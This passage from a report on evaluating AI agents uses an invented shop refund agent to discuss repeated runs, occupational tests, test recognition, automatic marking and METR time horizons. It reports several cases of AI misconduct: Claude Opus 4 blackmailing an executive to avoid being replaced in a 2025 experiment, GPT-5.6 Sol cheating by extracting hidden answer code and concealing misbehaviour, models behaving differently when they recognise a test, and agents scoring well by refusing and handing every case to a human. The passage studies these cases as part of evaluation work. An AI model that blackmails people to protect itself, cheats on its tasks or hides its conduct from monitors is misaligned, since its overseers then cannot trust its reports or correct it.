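| **Event, with a note about the double payment** | Carry it out | 18 of 20 |
| **Event, with the payment record already open** | Notice the problem and carry it out | 11 of 20 |
| **Event, with the payment record closed** | Look, notice and carry it out | 4 of 20 |

In this invented example, the agent knows the rule and nearly always follows it once someone points out the problem. It fails mostly because it doesn't check the record or doesn't see what the record means. Explaining the $100 limit again probably wouldn't help much. The shop could instead change the scaffold to add up the payments before every refund and show the agent the total. If the agent had scored 19 on the question and 5 with the note, the shop should first look for a missing tool or a confusing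 handover procedure.

The marking has to check how the agent handed the case to a human, as well as whether it paid any money. One agent in *AppSci-Bench* transferred a customer to a human but left out the required reason code, so the system recorded the reason as "other". The refund agent should pass only if it has paid nothing and has told the human about both payments.

The shop also needs some ordinary returns with a single payment. Without them, an agent that hands every customer to a human would get a perfect score. Qin and Zhao's main results include no such cases, so a high safety score could reflect either good judgement or a habit of refusing.

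Each event takes time to write and check, so the shop can't stage every problem it can think of. It could ask the agent a hundred "what if" questions, correct the policy where the answers are wrong, and then stage the events that would cost the shop the most if the agent mishandled them. It should also stage some events that the agent answered correctly in the questions, because Qin and Zhao's models answered nearly every question correctly and then broke the rules in most conversations.

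## How do the conditions of an AI evaluation differ from those of a workplace assessment?

Most of the evidence on testing practical skill comes from tests of people, and some of it may not apply to machines. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, addressed this question in 2022 by asking experts whether AI could pass the examinations that qualify people for their jobs.

### Vocational examinations for machines

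Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman describe how the project chose its tests and give several reasons for using occupational examinations. The marking criteria already exist, the tasks are usually well specified, and the pass mark is a minimum standard that people also have to meet.

The examinations also avoid a problem with more abstract tests. Research has found that people who do well on tests of general reasoning also tend to do well on other complex problems. The same may not be true of machines, so Staneva and colleagues warn against treating success on one task as a sign of a general ability that would carry over to another. An occupational task is informative even if success on it doesn't carry over, because employers want that task done.

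The project's 13 tasks came from German and American examinations in six occupations: metalwork, cosmetology, office management, dental assistance, nursing and product design. For example, candidates had to weld two pieces of aluminium or move a partly paralysed patient from a bed to a wheelchair. An office assistant had to analyse customer complaints in a spreadsheet and email proposed solutions to a manager.

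In the OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, twelve computer scientists rated how confident they were that current AI could do each task, but no AI took the tests. Their average ratings ranged from 10% to 92%. At least seven of the twelve agreed on nine of the tasks, judging that AI could do four and couldn't yet do five.

These ratings resemble answers to hypothetical questions, except that someone other than the candidate gave them. They also depended on how the tasks were described. One task was to make a 3D computer model, but the description didn't specify whether the object was a cup or a car. Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings, perhaps because the descriptions left out the difficulties, although some of those tasks may have been easier.

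In a second survey, the experts rated AI on separate capabilities and found the categories and scales confusing. The OECD then decided to look for other uses for the tasks. ChatGPT came out soon after both surveys, so their ratings are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

In an earlier volume of the project, Rüschoff points out that a person who memorises the answers to an intelligence test gets a score that no longer measures intelligence, and that training an AI often amounts to showing it the answers. She therefore expects an AI's success on one professional task to be little or no evidence that it can do a different one. But she thinks success would at least make it certain that the AI can complete the task it was tested on.

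Even this narrow conclusion needs repeated runs, since the AI may fail the same task next time. The contrast with people is also less sharp than it sounds, because pupils, soldiers and doctors who do well on one practical task often do badly on another. Rüschoff's recommendations for testing machines cover which occupations and tasks to choose, but not running a task more than once. She suggests starting with common occupations that have similar examination rules, but wants the tests eventually to cover a broad range of work and to include practical, written and oral tasks.

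### Six differences between people and agents

| Condition | A person at work | An agent in a test | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting again** | Remembers the last attempt, learns and tires | Can start every run from the same state | Repeats |
| **Copies** | Each employee has different weaknesses | Every copy has the same weaknesses | Variation |
| **Changes after the test** | Skills usually change gradually | The model, scaffold or budget can change overnight | Rerunning the same tasks after each change |
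| **What the assessor already knows** | Training, past work, sometimes months of observation | Often little beyond the recorded runs | Variation |
| **Context and colleagues** | Can look around, ask questions and get corrected | Has only what the task supplies | Variation, including tasks with missing information |
| **Consequences** | Real customers and real money | A database that the tester resets | Neither, since it takes a supervised trial |

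If the shop asked a job applicant to handle the water-bottle refund fifty times in an afternoon, the applicant would soon memorize the answer and might make careless mistakes from boredom, so the fiftieth attempt would measure something different from the first. The shop can start fifty copies of an agent from the same state at the same moment, which makes repeats cheaper and easier to interpret than with a person.

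Copying also increases the harm from an agent's lasting weaknesses. Suppose one of the shop's ten employees thinks the 30-day limit means 30 working days. If late requests are shared out evenly, that employee will handle about a tenth of them. If the agent makes the same mistake and handles every request, it can get all of them wrong. The shop therefore has a stronger reason to vary the requests when testing an agent than when testing one applicant.

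A vocational certificate can stay useful for years because the person who earned it is the one who does the job. A shop's AI agent, however, may have a new model by next month. The shop might also reduce how many steps the agent may take or how much text it may produce for each request. An agent that used to check the payment record could then run out of steps before checking it. After any such change, the shop should rerun its anchor tasks, the requests it keeps the same from one test to the next.

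Examiners of people can also use evidence from outside the examination. Staneva and colleagues note that many occupations require qualifications or experience as well as a pass. They cite a study in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 20 points above the pass mark on practice material for the American medical licensing examination. When a medical graduate does that, the examiners also know that the graduate has spent years in lectures and on hospital wards. A tester usually knows much less about a model's training, and the model may have seen the questions before. The test therefore has to cover more, using tasks that are new to the model.

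The lack of colleagues and workplace context can raise or lower an agent's score. An employee who isn't sure how to refund a gift can ask a colleague, while an agent in a test may have to guess. But the test may also include facts that an employee would have to find. OpenAI describes a related problem with coding tests built from real software projects. The original problem descriptions were written for people who worked them out in long exchanges, so they don't always make sense as self-contained tasks.

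The shop could deliberately leave the order number out of some requests and include a colleague, played by a person or another model, whom the agent can ask. Some questions to that colleague should be necessary and others a waste of time. Otherwise, an agent could do well by asking about everything.

The lack of real consequences in a test is harder to fix. A wrong refund upsets no real customer, and nobody writes back a week later to say the money never arrived. Adding repeats or variants wouldn't change this, so the shop would still need a supervised trial on real requests.

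### Typical and maximum performance

People often work differently when someone is assessing them. In 1988, the psychologists Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli distinguished maximum performance, how well people do when they try their hardest, from typical performance, how well they do on ordinary days. A test brings out maximum performance if people know they are being assessed, accept that they should do their best, and have to keep up the effort only for a short time.

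Sackett and his colleagues compared supermarket cashiers' results on a short test with records of their everyday work at the till. The two were only weakly related, so a manager couldn't rely on the test to identify the cashiers who would be fastest on an ordinary day.

In people, much of the gap comes from motivation. An agent doesn't get bored, but its testers can create a similar gap by choosing the best scaffold, improving the instructions, allowing a generous budget and counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. Although this is a sensible way to measure capability, the shop will probably run the agent on a tighter budget and give it one attempt per customer.

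Suppose a supplier reports that its agent solved 95% of refund requests within ten attempts, and the shop finds that it gets 75% right. Both figures could be correct, because the supplier measured the agent's maximum performance and the shop measured its typical performance. To estimate typical performance, the shop should use the settings it can afford to run every day and report the average success rate or pass^k. Adding more requests to the supplier's test would only make the estimate of maximum performance more precise.

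### Models that recognise a test

A cashier knows a test is taking place because someone says so, but a model may work it out from the test material. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed language models a mixture of test conversations and real ones and asked which were tests. The best model's score was equivalent to picking the test from a pair of one test and one real conversation 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

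A model that notices it is being tested may behave differently. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 managed email for a fictional company and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers didn't control which of these the model concluded, so something else about those runs may have caused part of the difference. The result is still a reason to doubt that a model that behaves well in an obvious test will also do so outside it.

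More recent models also reason about their tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and saw it reason a good deal about the evaluation environment. The model also cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and it did so fairly openly. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it meant that OpenAI's monitoring could detect such behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

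If a model can recognise a test, repeating that test will mostly show how the model behaves in it. Fifty varied requests have the same weakness if every customer has an invented name and every order comes from the same small database. Shops sometimes check on their staff with mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers. The refund shop could test its agent the same way, by sending requests through the normal chat and reversing any refunds afterwards. It could also give the agent copies of real requests and compare the agent's decisions on them with its decisions on the invented requests.

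### What automatic marking misses

A workplace assessor can reject work for reasons nobody wrote down in advance, while a marking program checks only what its author thought of. To see how much this matters, METR (2026) compared the automatic marking of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, with the judgment of people who maintain the software.

Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 repairs by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. All the repairs in the main comparison had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers said whether they would accept each one or ask for changes. They also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

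Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic ones, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected repairs were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the software or failed to solve the original problem.

The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't make acceptable repairs. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later ones may do better. Expert judgment also has its own problems. In the tests of pupils and soldiers, trained markers with clear rules mostly agreed with one another, but these maintainers approved only 68% of the repairs that their own projects had once accepted.

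Automatic marking can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that a project's tests often check for the particular change its programmers made, so they may fail a different solution that works. This seems to have been less common in METR's study. Maintainers reviewed a small sample of repairs that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected repair for only one of them.

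For the refund agent, a program can check that $54.04 reached the right card, but it may not detect that the agent told the customer about someone else's order or left no note explaining an unusual decision. The program will miss the same fault in every repeat. New requests may produce other kinds of fault, but someone still has to read the conversations to find them. A member of the shop's staff could read a random sample of the conversations that passed and say whether they would have been happy to send those replies themselves.

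### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR is best known for its time horizons. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of software task that it can complete half the time, where "length" means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR fits a curve to each AI's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The number a is higher for a more capable AI, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the time horizon is 2 to the power a/b.

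For example, an AI with a = 3 and b = 0.5 has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, but the same curve gives it an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about nine minutes. A 64-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI can safely work alone for 64 minutes.

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation shows how much a horizon can depend on marking. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same kind of scaffold.

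| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Count it as failure** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Leave those runs out** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count it as success** | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The second interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

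A shop should count cheating as failure, because the customer still needs the refund. For someone testing what a model is able to do, counting a shortcut as failure may be too harsh and counting it as success is too generous, because the shortcut doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Repeating the task wouldn't help, because the bug that allowed the shortcut would be there in every run. The tester has to fix the bug and run the task again. METR also thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a shop that rewrites its instructions should check for cheating again.

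### A statistical critique of time horizons

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a more flexible curve to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Their curve was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that took people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AIs than those that took two minutes.

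On METR's chart, a rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian find that the first is a much smaller step in capability. Their curve also predicted success better on tasks they had held back.

The correction mainly affects older AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential growth. Their warning about the future may matter more. Tasks that take people weeks could have another flat stretch or a steep one, which a method that assumes a straight line wouldn't detect.

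They also found that repeats of a task agreed with one another more often than METR's curve implies. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the AI either succeeded every time or failed every time. That figure should have been about 60% if an AI's chance of success depended only on a task's length. So an AI with a one-hour horizon is more like a worker who can do some hour-long tasks and can't do others than one who has an even chance on each. Repeating a task many times then adds little to an estimate of the horizon, so their statistical model gives extra repeats less weight.

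Nguyen and Fithian list other conditions that a time horizon has to meet, including that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are accurate. They assume both hold. The second assumption isn't safe, because METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

The time a person needs for a task can also be a poor guide to AI success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time predicted AI success weakly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The refund shop shouldn't assume that its agent can handle a partial refund just because an employee could do it in two minutes.

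### Tests built from paid work

Two tests from 2025 were designed to be closer to paid work. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each requires a product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

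The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and game design. The projects took freelancers about 29 hours on average, compared with about seven for a GDPval task. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

In the autumn the two tests came out, the best model on GDPval equalled or beat the human expert on almost half the tasks, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard. The models and agents tested weren't identical, but most of the gap probably comes from the length and kind of work. Either figure could be reported as a measure of how well AI does professional work, so a claim of competence needs to name its domain.

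These first results are also a poor guide to current agents. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the experts in about 71% of GDPval comparisons.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out much of what happens at work. In GDPval, the AI gets a full description of the task and the necessary files, then has to produce a finished product. Models did worse when OpenAI removed some of the context. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need discussions with the client or work in a team. Paying professionals to mark long pieces of work is expensive, which makes it hard to run each task many times.

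METR has moved in a similar direction. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. The update added longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

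In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show the same weakness in everyday use, with AI managing much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can mark them. His evidence is a good reason not to use METR's chart to predict how AI will do in ordinary jobs, but it doesn't show that the chart is wrong about the tasks METR tested. An AI could do well on those and still struggle with messier work.
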